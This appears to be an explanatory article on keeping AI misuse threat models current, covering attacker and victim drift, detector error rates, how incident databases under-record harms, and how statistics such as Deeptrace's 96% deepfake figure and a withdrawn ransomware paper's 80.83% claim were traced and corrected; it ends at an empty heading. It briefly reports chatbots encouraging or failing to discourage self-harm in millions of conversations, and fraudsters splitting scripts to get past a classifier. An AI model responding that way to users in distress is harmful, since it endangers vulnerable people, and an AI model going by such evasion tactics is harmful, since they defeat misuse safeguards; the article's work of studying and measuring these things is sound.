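# Keeping AI misuse threat models current as attackers and victims change

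## What a misuse threat model contains and how it goes out of date

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice, a teenager makes a fake nude image of a classmate, or a criminal group has a chatbot write code for breaking into a company's network. A misuse threat model is a written account of who may misuse an AI system, against whom, by what method, how often and with what harm. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers write threat models and use them to choose safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. Safeguards include refusals, classifiers (programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless), account bans and rules on who gets access.

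A threat model describes the world as its writers knew it when they wrote it. Since then, attackers may have learned new methods, new people may have started using the tools, and the victims may be different people. These changes are hard to notice because hardly anyone observes misuse directly. People see reports, complaints and log entries, and the number of these can double in a year when only a reporting form has changed.

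### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "threat profile" in its draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). A profile consists of the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. It does not list the victim separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, where they divide a scenario into actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They then estimate how many actors there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.

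Put together, that gives six parts: attacker (with skill, resources and motive), victim, tool, route, frequency and severity. Suppose a company sells a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Its threat model might look like this, with invented entries:

| Part | Entry | What the entry decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person, no technical skill, a few hundred dollars, wants money | Before release, testers try to get round the safeguards with at least that much skill and money |
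| Victim | People over 70 who get a call from a supposed grandchild | The reporting channel is a phone line, open to people without an account |
| Tool | The company's own service, through an ordinary account | Bans and identity checks are worth having |
| Route | A clip from social media, a script about an arrest, a phone call | The classifier flags scripts that combine a family emergency with a request for money |
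| Frequency | A few hundred attempts a month | How many staff review the flags |
| Severity | A few thousand dollars per victim | How much inconvenience honest customers have to put up with |

A change to one entry in the threat model can make a safeguard useless. If the fraudster switches to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it, the company can no longer detect the fraud in its logs or stop it with bans.

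The attacker entry matters most, because it determines what the test results show. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete argument that a hypothetical AI assistant's safeguards keep risk low. Its attacker is a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts therefore write a set of harmful requests that represents the novice's path to harm, and the testers must be more competent on average than individual novices. A good result is evidence about novices but only weak evidence about a funded group with specialists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accordingly recommends that developers name the threat actors and assumptions alongside each safeguard requirement. One capability can also need several entries. NIST gives the example of automated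 searches for software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use quite differently.

An entry can also be wrong from the start. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, recall that in the 1980s US government analysts worried that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead came from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities. The analysts identified the right technology but misjudged the attacker and the motive. This failure differs from going out of date, but fixing either one requires someone to compare the entries with observed misuse.

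### Three kinds of drift, and something that looks like drift

Drift is a change over time in attackers, victims or methods that makes a threat model or a detector less accurate. In the voice-cloning example, the attackers change when organised call centres join lone fraudsters. The victims change when calls start going to payroll clerks, who hear their director's voice asking for an urgent transfer. The methods change when fraudsters start generating harmless-looking sentences one at a time instead of submitting a whole script.

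These changes often arrive together (payroll clerks need a different script from grandparents), but it is useful to distinguish them because each one breaks a different safeguard. The call centres invalidate the pre-release tests. The payroll clerks will never ring a phone line for pensioners. Split scripts get past the classifier but don't affect the tests or the phone line. Some drift is predictable from release. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects new methods of evasion to emerge during deployment, and more people to try them.

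A change in how people measure misuse can produce the same rising curve even when there is no drift. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, a US channel for reports of child sexual exploitation, began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these counts measured misuse, it would have risen 22-fold from 2024 to 2025. But according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), Amazon made 380,000 of the nearly half a million reports in the first half of 2025, after it scanned the training data for its AI models and found files that matched a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon said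 none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

Without Amazon's share, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, still six times the 2024 total, so something besides Amazon's reporting may well have grown. But the remaining reports also cover different things. More than 12,000 concern material that companies found in training data, and more than 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. A threat model revised to match the headline figure would mostly reflect one company's scanning.

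### One count, three unknowns

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both borrow from epidemiology, and both name the same three factors behind any raw count of incidents. As a product:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{recording probability}$$

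Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur. It can be measured in customers of the voice service, clips generated, or people who receive a call. Harm per unit of exposure is how often that opportunity leads to harm, such as the number of frauds per thousand calls. Recording probability is the chance that a harm that occurred appears in a given data source. It depends on whether the victim notices the harm and tells anyone, whether a journalist or an official records it, and under which category. It also depends on when one checks the data, because reports can arrive late. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days, so the latest months of a series built from such reports will show fewer incidents than occurred.

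The count alone cannot determine any of the three unknowns in the identity. Suppose recorded voice frauds rise from 200 to 400 in a year. Fraudsters may have made twice as many calls, or they may have deceived twice as many people with the same number of calls, or banks may have added "AI voice" to their complaint forms. The first two explanations call for different safeguards, and the third calls for none. A flat count is no more reassuring, because calls could have tripled while victims became a third as likely to report the fraud.

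Mengesha and colleagues work through a real case in which chatbots respond badly to users in distress. This is a malfunction, not misuse, but the arithmetic is the same. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Total harm therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, while harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33. Over the same period, the matching entries about individual people in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, rose from two to six. In the identity, this tripling is the product of a threefold rise in exposure, a fall of nearly half in harm per conversation, and a rise in recording probability by a factor of about 1.8.

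That last factor should not be given much weight, because it rests on counts of only two and six. The entries record what happened to people, whereas the estimates count bad replies, so "recording" here includes the chance that a bad reply led to something a newspaper would cover. The estimates also apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot. With allowance for errors of a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, the probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell was 58.6%, but this is still a better conclusion than "incidents tripled".

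Deliberate misuse is harder to measure because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks mostly go unreported. In the same framework, cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable. Voice-clone fraud was classifiable only with a weak denominator, because the available exposure figure covers a broad population rather than the people fraudsters targeted. The natural unit of exposure for misuse is the attempt. The number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, and outsiders rarely know either of these two quantities, which are among the four that Murray and colleagues use.

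The identity counts a $200 fraud and a $2 million fraud as one incident each, so severity needs its own line. It also requires every record to represent a real harm of the type being measured. Amazon's reports did not meet that requirement if the question was how much abuse material people make with AI. Analysts have to sort out such entries before dividing by exposure.

### Detection errors and changing definitions

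When a company counts misuse with its own detector, the probability that misuse is recorded depends on the detector's errors. The false negative rate is the share of real misuse that the detector misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless use that it flags. A stricter setting usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

An invented example shows why both matter. A service handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse. Its detector has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it catches 800 cases of misuse, misses 200, and flags 9,990 harmless requests. Only about 7% of its flags are correct. If attackers then change their wording and the false negative rate rises to 60%, the detector misses 600 cases, three times as many, but the total number of flags drops by less than 4%. Someone watching only that total would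 probably notice no change, or mistake the small drop for an improvement.

*DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic-comment moderation, starts from the same difficulty. Coded language or abuse of a particular group can increase while the text as a whole changes only modestly, so the study monitors the likely trouble spots separately. Goldstein and Sastry also point out that if missed cases differ systematically from detected ones, any analysis of the detected ones is biased. A threat model built from detected cases may therefore not describe the attackers who evade detection.

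A detector can also go wrong because the definition of harm has changed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formalizes this. Let $X$ be the features of an input and $Y$ its correct label. A change in $P(X)$ is a change in the mix of inputs, such as more requests in Portuguese or more scripts about payroll. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the same input now deserves a different label. The paper's example is tax law, where an amendment can change which taxpayers count as compliant even though their behavior hasn't changed.

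In content moderation the second change can be large. *Case as Judge* (2026) includes a dataset of 50,000 notes in which a change of policy altered the labels of 10,000. A detector that labelled every note correctly under the old policy would mislabel a fifth of them under the new one, even if attackers changed nothing. Giving a detector the new policy does not guarantee that it will follow it. When *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image classifiers under changing policies, existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the policy in force.

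A change in $P(X)$ may be drift, so whoever maintains the threat model needs to check who is sending the new inputs. If the policy changes, they need to relabel the old data before comparing one year with the next. Coded language is hard to place in either category. When abusers adopt an innocent phrase as a code word, its correct label changes even though the policy has not, and this is drift in the full sense.

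### Where the evidence comes from

Five kinds of source provide evidence about these quantities. Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms, mostly built from news stories; the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Victim surveys ask a sample of people what has happened to them, so they can include victims who never reported it. Usage telemetry is the evidence of misuse that a provider finds in the logs of its own service. Attacker investigations use accounts, forums and leaked messages to find out who particular people or groups are and how they work. In red-team tests, people or programs attack a system's safeguards, which measures what an attacker could do but not how many attackers are doing it.

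## Checking where the inherited statistics came from

A threat model usually also contains numbers that its writers took from a news story, a policy paper or a vendor's press release rather than from any of these sources. Often nobody on the team has seen the original count. The numbers may still be accurate, but a team that doesn't know who counted what, and where, can't notice when a number stops being true.

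### The record for each number

The check starts with a list of every number the threat model rests on, including those implied by words such as "most", "rarely" and "fast-growing". Somebody then follows the citations for each number back to the publication that first reported the original count. That publication is the evidence, and later articles that only repeat its number don't add to it.

The checker then records the sampling frame, which is the set of places, people or accounts that the original researchers examined. The checker also notes when they collected the data, often long before publication, and quotes their definition of what they counted, because definitions tend to widen with retelling. The record also covers what the publisher stood to gain from a high or low figure, who has repeated it since, and which safeguard depends on it. If time is short, it makes sense to start with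 the figures whose safeguards would change if the true value were half or double the reported one.

Finally, each number needs an expiry date, after which nobody may use it to justify a safeguard without looking for a newer one. The date depends on how fast the quantity changes. A count of fake videos online may stay usable for a few months, and the proportion of victims who are women probably for longer. Reassuring numbers need a date too, including results from early tests that found little uplift (how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than without it).

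### Deeptrace's 96%

Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has altered or generated to imitate real people. The best-known statistic about them comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection technology. Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, classed 96% as pornographic and reported that all the pornographic ones depicted women.

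They collected the data in June and July 2019. For pornography, they searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake", and used Google and links from forums to find sites devoted to deepfake pornography. For other deepfakes, they looked at YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A keyword search on YouTube mostly returned videos *about* deepfakes, so there they counted only videos from channels and creators that specialised in making them.

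The researchers counted 13,254 videos on the dedicated pornography sites and 802 on mainstream ones. Together these make up 96% of the 14,678 videos they found, leaving 622 elsewhere. But the search covered pornography more thoroughly than other videos. The researchers left out deepfakes on ordinary YouTube channels, and on two of the dedicated sites they included videos that people might have made without any AI. Both choices raise the pornographic share. If the search missed as many non-pornographic videos as it found, the share falls to 92%. For the share to fall to half, the search would have had to miss more than 13,000, over twenty times as many as it found. The finding that most public deepfake videos were pornographic is therefore solid, but the exact figure of 96% is much less certain.

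The finding about women comes from only five of the dedicated sites. The researchers took names from page code and video titles, then looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database. A private person whose former partner uploaded a fake would probably not have an entry there. This may partly explain another result, that 99% of the people in these videos worked in entertainment.

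Ajder acknowledged other limits in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The team had largely skipped the dark web and had not gone much beyond the English-speaking internet. He also said they had found no pornographic deepfakes of men, which the reporter attributed largely to the tastes of the people who made and traded the videos on forums.

Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 videos, but their report also describes harms that a count of videos can't include. DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, produced still images and had 95,464 active users in June 2019, according to its makers. In March 2019, someone who sounded like the head of a German company persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to transfer $243,000. Nobody has published proof that the voice was synthetic, but even if it was, the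 count would exclude this fraud because it involved audio, not video.

The word "videos" soon disappeared from headlines about the finding. Silicon Republic's 2019 headline was *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature*. VICE quoted the finding correctly, but its headline, *Most deepfakes are porn harassment not fake news*, referred to deepfakes in general.

### The 2023 figures and the fact-check

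In 2023 Security Hero, a vendor also known as Home Security Heroes, published a report with a title very similar to Deeptrace's and higher percentages. According to Euronews (2023), the report found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in those were women. It counted 95,820 videos in total, and the vendor advertised a 550% increase since 2019. That increase compares the report's total with Deeptrace's 14,678. Different companies ran the two searches, four years apart, so an unknown part of the growth may come from Security Hero having looked in more places.

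Other counts from the same year show how much the total depends on what is counted. A news story in the AI Incident Database (2023) reports an anonymous researcher's tally of at least 244,625 uploads to 35 sites over seven years. Of these, 113,000 came in the first nine months of 2023, more than the 95,820 videos Security Hero gave as the total for the whole internet. Some uploads may be duplicates or no longer online, but Security Hero's figure was clearly the number of videos one company had found. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study, found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on a single site.

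Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly used both sets of percentages on 26 January 2026. Connie Egan and Diane Forsythe used the 2023 figures. Gerry Carroll said that 96% of deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of that material features women, combining the 2019 figure for pornography with the 2023 figure for women. His office got the figures from a campaign group's press release, which cited Deeptrace under its later name, Sensity.

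FactCheckNI, a local fact-checking organisation, judged each statistic "supported by evidence" on the basis of the two vendors' reports. The checkers traced the numbers to their first publication and noted that both publishers were cybersecurity firms, but they did not ask whether "all deepfakes" was a fair description of what the firms had searched. For support they pointed to the International AI Safety Report, a large review by researchers from many countries, whose first edition in 2025 cited the same Deeptrace study.

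That edition also introduced an error. In the passage FactCheckNI quotes, its writers said that female entertainers were the targets of 99% of deepfake *abuse* on pornography sites and 81% on YouTube, followed by female politicians with 12% on YouTube. But Ajder and colleagues' YouTube sample consisted of non-pornographic videos, and 61% of the people in it were men. The 81% and 12% were the shares of entertainers and politicians of either sex. This is clear from the second page of the 2019 report, but a reader who trusted the more prestigious source would have copied the mistake.

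The statistic's claim that women are the great majority of people shown in sexual deepfakes on public sites has held up. The larger 2023 count agrees with the earlier one, and the news story about the anonymous researcher's tally also describes the abuse as mostly aimed at women. Neither count includes images that pupils share in private chats, so newer victim surveys are a better guide to how many boys and men those images affect.

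The 96% figure never meant that 96% of the *harm* from deepfakes is sexual. There is no common measure for comparing the harm of a fake video of an actress with a million views, a fake nude that thirty classmates have seen, and a phone call that costs a company $243,000. Public videos are also the easiest of these to count.

Suppose a company that runs an image and video generator has inherited the 96%. Its record could look like this (the safeguard is invented):

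| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number as inherited | "96% of deepfakes are pornographic, and all the victims are women" |
| First publication | Ajder and colleagues, September 2019 |
| Sampling frame | Ten mainstream pornography sites, dedicated deepfake pornography sites and four video hosts, all on the English-speaking internet; for gender, five dedicated sites only |
| Date of the data | 1 June to 31 July 2019 |
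| Definition | Publicly hosted videos, without still images, audio or private messages |
| Publisher's interest | Sold deepfake detection and monitoring |
| Later repetitions | News coverage in 2019, a campaign group's press release, the International AI Safety Report in 2025, the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2026; none of them new evidence |
| Safeguard it supports | A block on sexual images and videos of real people |
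| Number at its true scope | "In mid-2019, about 96% of the deepfake videos one company found on public English-language sites were pornographic" |
| Expiry date | Total count: July 2020. Percentages: July 2021, or as soon as someone publishes a count with a wider frame |

The expiry dates are a reasoned judgment. Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, and its total grew by 84% over the next seven months. At that pace it would double about every eight months, so a one-year expiry date was generous for the count, but the percentages had no such trend.

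Given this record, the company keeps its block on sexual content, because the statistic still supports it when limited to its true scope. It would have to reconsider a filter that recognises only famous faces, since the 99% figure for entertainers partly reflects how the researchers identified people. It also has no basis for assigning 96% of its review staff to sexual content and 4% to fraud.

### The 80.83% of ransomware attacks

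Deeptrace at least measured something, but a more recent figure did not hold up when people looked for the measurement behind it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported on ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for estimating cyber risk.

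The authors listed eight ransomware groups that they considered AI-enabled and added up all the attacks recorded for those groups, which came to 2,272. They divided this by 2,811 "total recorded ransomware events" to get 80.83%.

Every attack by a listed group therefore counted as an AI attack. If one member of LockBit, the largest group, had once used a chatbot to polish an email, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would have gone into the numerator. In the body of the paper, the authors attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes what they counted, but in the summary they write that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

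The denominator is also a problem, because it covers only ten groups and not all ransomware. A later table in the paper lists attacks per year by the "top 10 AI-associated" groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The missing 19% comes from the two groups that were not among the eight, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199. The table's heading describes all ten groups as AI-associated, which would make the figure 100%. Elsewhere the paper says that the top ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is a different claim with the same number.

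The evidence that the eight groups used AI was thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the list cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the list cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, a prediction about the following year. Only FunkSec's source has a title calling the group's ransomware AI-powered, and FunkSec had 74 attacks, under 3% of the 2,811.

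Even so, the statistic kept spreading. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The same month, Rosenquist (2025) used the headline *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*. Both versions are slightly stronger than the sentence in the paper, and both named MIT to readers who had no reason to add up a column of attacks.

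The objections came in October. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and pointed out that some of the groups it described as AI-driven had been running before generative AI was widely available. Gooding noted that the authors had published neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled". She also said that companies pay to collaborate on working papers from the MIT programme behind the paper, and that these papers do not go through independent peer review. She contrasted the paper with two annual reports for 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, described attackers using AI for phishing emails, voice cloning and sorting stolen data, and Verizon found that stolen passwords and unpatched software were still the main ways in. Neither report had evidence of AI running anything close to 80% of ransomware attacks.

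By 31 October MIT had taken the paper down. TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward* (2025) that a note in its place described the paper as "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel promised a new version as fast as possible and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The 80.83% figure was not a measurement if no way to measure AI use in ransomware had yet been found. MIT Sloan also edited its article about the research, and the editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* still refers to a working paper "that is being updated". No revised version appears to have come out.

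The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown, and a threat model should record it as unknown rather than low. The model should also include an expiry date for the critics' remarks. When Beaumont and others said in October 2025 that they had never seen an AI ransomware incident, they were describing cases up to that month. Quoting them at the end of 2026 as proof that attackers don't use AI would be as unfounded as relying on the withdrawn figure to show that they do.

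### A blog post that became a "study"

Sometimes a statistic is repeated accurately but its source is misdescribed. The AI Incident Database published a blog post about deepfake fraud, and a newspaper called it a "study" in a headline. The difference matters because most of the database's entries start as news stories. A journalist reports a fraud, the database adds it, somebody writes a post about a group of entries, and another journalist reports the post as research. A reader who has seen the first and last stories will think that a study has confirmed what the newspapers were reporting.

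This kind of post can still be useful for a threat model, because the maintainer can learn from a well-described fraud what script the caller used and whom they rang. Those details belong under "route" and "victim". The maintainer can't use the post to fill in "frequency", since nobody knows how many frauds the press didn't report, but people are tempted to do so because it is called a "study".

Opinion surveys go through a similar change. Gooding describes one, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The threat analyst Harlan Carvey commented that such surveys measure what people fear. A definition field in the record makes it hard to mistake "38% of security chiefs are most worried about this" for "38% of attacks".

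### Why such numbers last

This problem predates AI. Max Singer's 1971 essay *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, which The Arizona Skeptic reprinted in full in 1992, challenged the common belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole between two and five billion dollars' worth of property a year. The reasoning behind that belief looked sound. If there were 100,000 addicts and each spent $30 a day, they would need about $1.1 billion a year. Since a dealer in stolen goods pays perhaps a quarter of their value, the addicts would have to steal more than $4 billion's worth.

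Singer instead estimated how much property all thieves in the city stole. Shops sold about $15 billion of goods a year, so if shoplifters took 1%, a generous estimate, that was $150 million. If one in five of the 2.5 million households had a burglary every year, at $200 each, that added $100 million. Muggings, at 800,000 a year and $100 each, added another $80 million. (The reprint has $8 million, but his total of "some $300 million" shows that this is a slip.) Even if addicts had committed every one of these thefts, they could not have stolen a fifth of the lower estimate. Singer thought a quarter of a billion was nearer the truth. His inputs were guesses, but he chose them so that being off by a factor of two would not change the conclusion and being off by a factor of ten would be very surprising.

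The same check, whether a part is larger than the whole, exposed the weakness of Security Hero's total above. It takes minutes and doesn't require access to the original data.

Singer also described where one such number came from. In the early 1950s, a US Senate committee wanted to know how much money gambling took in. California's crime commission said $12 billion and an expert in Chicago said $30 billion, so the staff settled on $20 billion as a balance between the two.

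Thirteen years after Singer's essay, Reuter (1984), in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, found that official estimates still attributed more of certain property crimes to addicts than had occurred in total. He gave several reasons why such estimates persisted. The public expects a government to know the size of a problem, so agencies produce a figure whether or not they know it. Many people have an interest in keeping the figure high, and almost nobody has an interest in keeping it accurate. Scholars had paid little systematic attention to the estimates. Most important, he thought, the numbers hardly mattered, because the government responded to the problem being big regardless of how big it was.

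Much of this applies to AI misuse. A high number benefits vendors of detection software, gets campaigners a hearing and gives journalists a headline. Reuter's last reason also explains why the record has a field for the safeguard. Nobody loses anything when a wrong number appears only in the introduction to a policy document, but somebody has a reason to check a number that is used to decide how many people review flagged content.

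### How one answer can make a billion dollars

Estimates of money lost to crime online have a further weakness, which is arithmetical. They mostly come from surveys, and Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, worked out how fragile these are. A survey asks $n$ people what they lost and scales the answers up to a population of $N$:

$$\text{estimated total loss} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

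Here $\ell_i$ is the loss that person $i$ reports. With 1,000 respondents and a population of 200 million, every reported dollar adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion, whether the claim is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the sum by $500, so it would take a hundred such victims to offset one false claim of $50,000. In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey on identity theft, with nearly 5,000 respondents, the analysts threw out two answers as implausible. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

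Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes. If 2% of people have been victims, a survey of 1,000 people includes about 20 of them. If losses are as unevenly spread as wealth is in the United States, one of those victims accounts for about half of the estimated total. Florêncio and Herley calculated that one estimate of phishing losses, from a survey of 4,000 people, was based on about three victims. Invented answers also have a larger effect when a crime is rare. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% make things up, half of the reported cases may be false.

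They concluded that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the cybercrime surveys they examined. That is too sweeping as a rule for every survey. A yes-or-no question such as "has anyone used a fake image of you?" avoids the outlier problem, because a single false answer changes the result by only one respondent. Rare events are still a problem, and so is the greater willingness of victims to answer. If victims are five times as willing as other people, the estimated rate comes out about five times too high. In *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, Shostack, whose own criticism of security surveys the two authors quote, also wanted to make a small exception.

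Florêncio and Herley's tests for estimates of money lost can be added directly to the provenance record. They would discard any survey whose publisher does not disclose the method, and any that reports the mean loss without the median or some other measure of concentration. If the mean is many times the median, a few people account for most of the estimate. In one set of complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575. A figure for losses to voice-clone fraud needs the same checks, above all on how many respondents were victims.

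### When the early number is the best there is

A statistic with a flawed history can still be worth keeping, as Deeptrace's count of deepfakes was. In 2019 politicians and journalists worried mostly about faked videos of candidates before elections, but the count showed that the people already being harmed were overwhelmingly women in fake pornography. A team that rejected it for its narrow scope would have been left with the election scenario, for which there was even less data, and might have built nothing for the women.

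Experts outside the company saw value in the report at the time. Hany Farid, who studies synthetic media at Berkeley, told IEEE Spectrum that there was "a lot of value in trying to understand the deepfake landscape", even though specialists would find little in the report surprising. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, who also work on the subject, thought it useful for lawmakers. Both wanted the next count to be peer-reviewed and led by a university, and Lyu suggested public funding for it.

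Singer noted that his correction, which cut the estimate to a tenth, did not make the problem go away. A quarter of a billion dollars in stolen property was still a great deal, he wrote, and more than the city's addicts received in treatment and prevention.

A team can restate a doubtful number to cover only what was measured, then see whether it is still useful. Deeptrace's figure is. A large majority of the deepfake videos on public English-language sites in mid-2019 were pornographic, and nearly all the identifiable people in them were women. That justifies a safeguard until a better count is available. The ransomware figure, once restated, is that eight groups carried out 81% of the attacks by ten groups in 2024. This no longer says anything about AI, so a team loses nothing by deleting it, and the entry for AI use in ransomware stays open until someone investigates the attackers themselves.

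## Counting incidents and official reports

Someone who wants a better number than the one they inherited will probably start with the public incident databases. These are free to search and cover most kinds of misuse, but they mainly record incidents that reached the news. Official reporting systems don't depend on journalists in the same way, but one company can supply most of the reports.

### How cases get into the databases

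Three collections supply most of the data for research on AI incidents. In the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors decide which of them describe a harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues found that by mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions and contained 1,460 incidents. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the incident count depends partly on what roughly 100 people read.

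The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count the same fraud twice, once when the fraud is reported and again when the trial is reported months later. Human editors curate the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

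Duplicate reports can change a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because some of its entries covered many harms. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries.

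In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections. They counted an event and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. When it was unclear whether two records described the same event, they kept both, because wrongly merging them would remove an incident from the count. The total therefore probably still includes some duplicates.

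Labels also affect how much misuse a search finds. Under the rules Allmendinger and colleagues used, a fake political video counts as misuse if a campaign, a state or some other known group made or spread it, but a single fake with no identified maker counts as misinformation. An incident can therefore be in the database but not be counted as misuse because the attacker hid well.

### Six filters

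Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, if a caller used a cloned voice to convince a retired teacher in Porto that her grandson was under arrest, and she sent €3,000, the fraud would by their account have to pass all six to appear there.

She detects the fraud when she phones her grandson that evening. People who got the same call and hung up have no loss to report, so most of the attacker's failures are already missing from the count at this stage. The count also misses people who never learn that they are victims, such as a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude of her in a chat she can't see.

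The teacher can attribute the fraud to AI only if she realises that software produced the voice. If she thinks the caller was a good mimic, her case is counted as ordinary fraud. Counts that depend on victims recognising AI therefore miss most attackers who use it behind the scenes, for example to translate a script or choose whom to call, and mainly include those whose victims can see or hear its output.

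Next, someone has to make a lasting record of the incident. The teacher's bank may log only a payment that she authorised, and she has no recording of the call. Fraudsters who phone are harder to trace at this stage than those who leave messages, and victims who don't deal with a bank, school or police force may leave no record at all.

The fraud is disclosed only if the teacher, or someone else who knows about it, is willing to talk. She may be ashamed, and a defrauded company may worry about its reputation. People blackmailed with sexual images have a strong reason to keep quiet, which benefits their attackers. Governments may also suppress terrorism cases to protect national security.

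If she does tell a local newspaper, a contributor or a news service still has to pick up the article. Contributors to the AI Incident Database sometimes search in other languages with translation software, but a Portuguese story is less likely to be picked up than an English one. Voice-clone fraud is news the first time it happens in a country but usually not the fiftieth, so attackers who repeat a familiar trick go uncounted at the capture stage.

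Finally, the case has to fit the database's scope. If the newspaper mentions the teacher only as one of 200 pensioners in an article about a wave of frauds, editors looking for separate incidents may reject the article or record it as a single entry.

The chance of passing all six filters is the product of the chances at each one, where every chance is conditional on having passed the filters before it:

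$$p_{\text{recorded}} = p_{\text{detected}} \times p_{\text{attributed}} \times p_{\text{recorded somewhere}} \times p_{\text{disclosed}} \times p_{\text{captured}} \times p_{\text{in scope}}$$

If half the cases pass each of the six filters, one in 64 reaches the database. Small differences between groups also multiply. If pensioners are three quarters as likely as company directors to pass each filter, a fraud against a pensioner is less than a fifth as likely to appear ($0.75^6 \approx 0.18$). A maintainer who based a threat model's victim entry on the database alone would conclude that fraudsters prefer directors, even if they targeted both groups equally.

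### The test against California's collision reports

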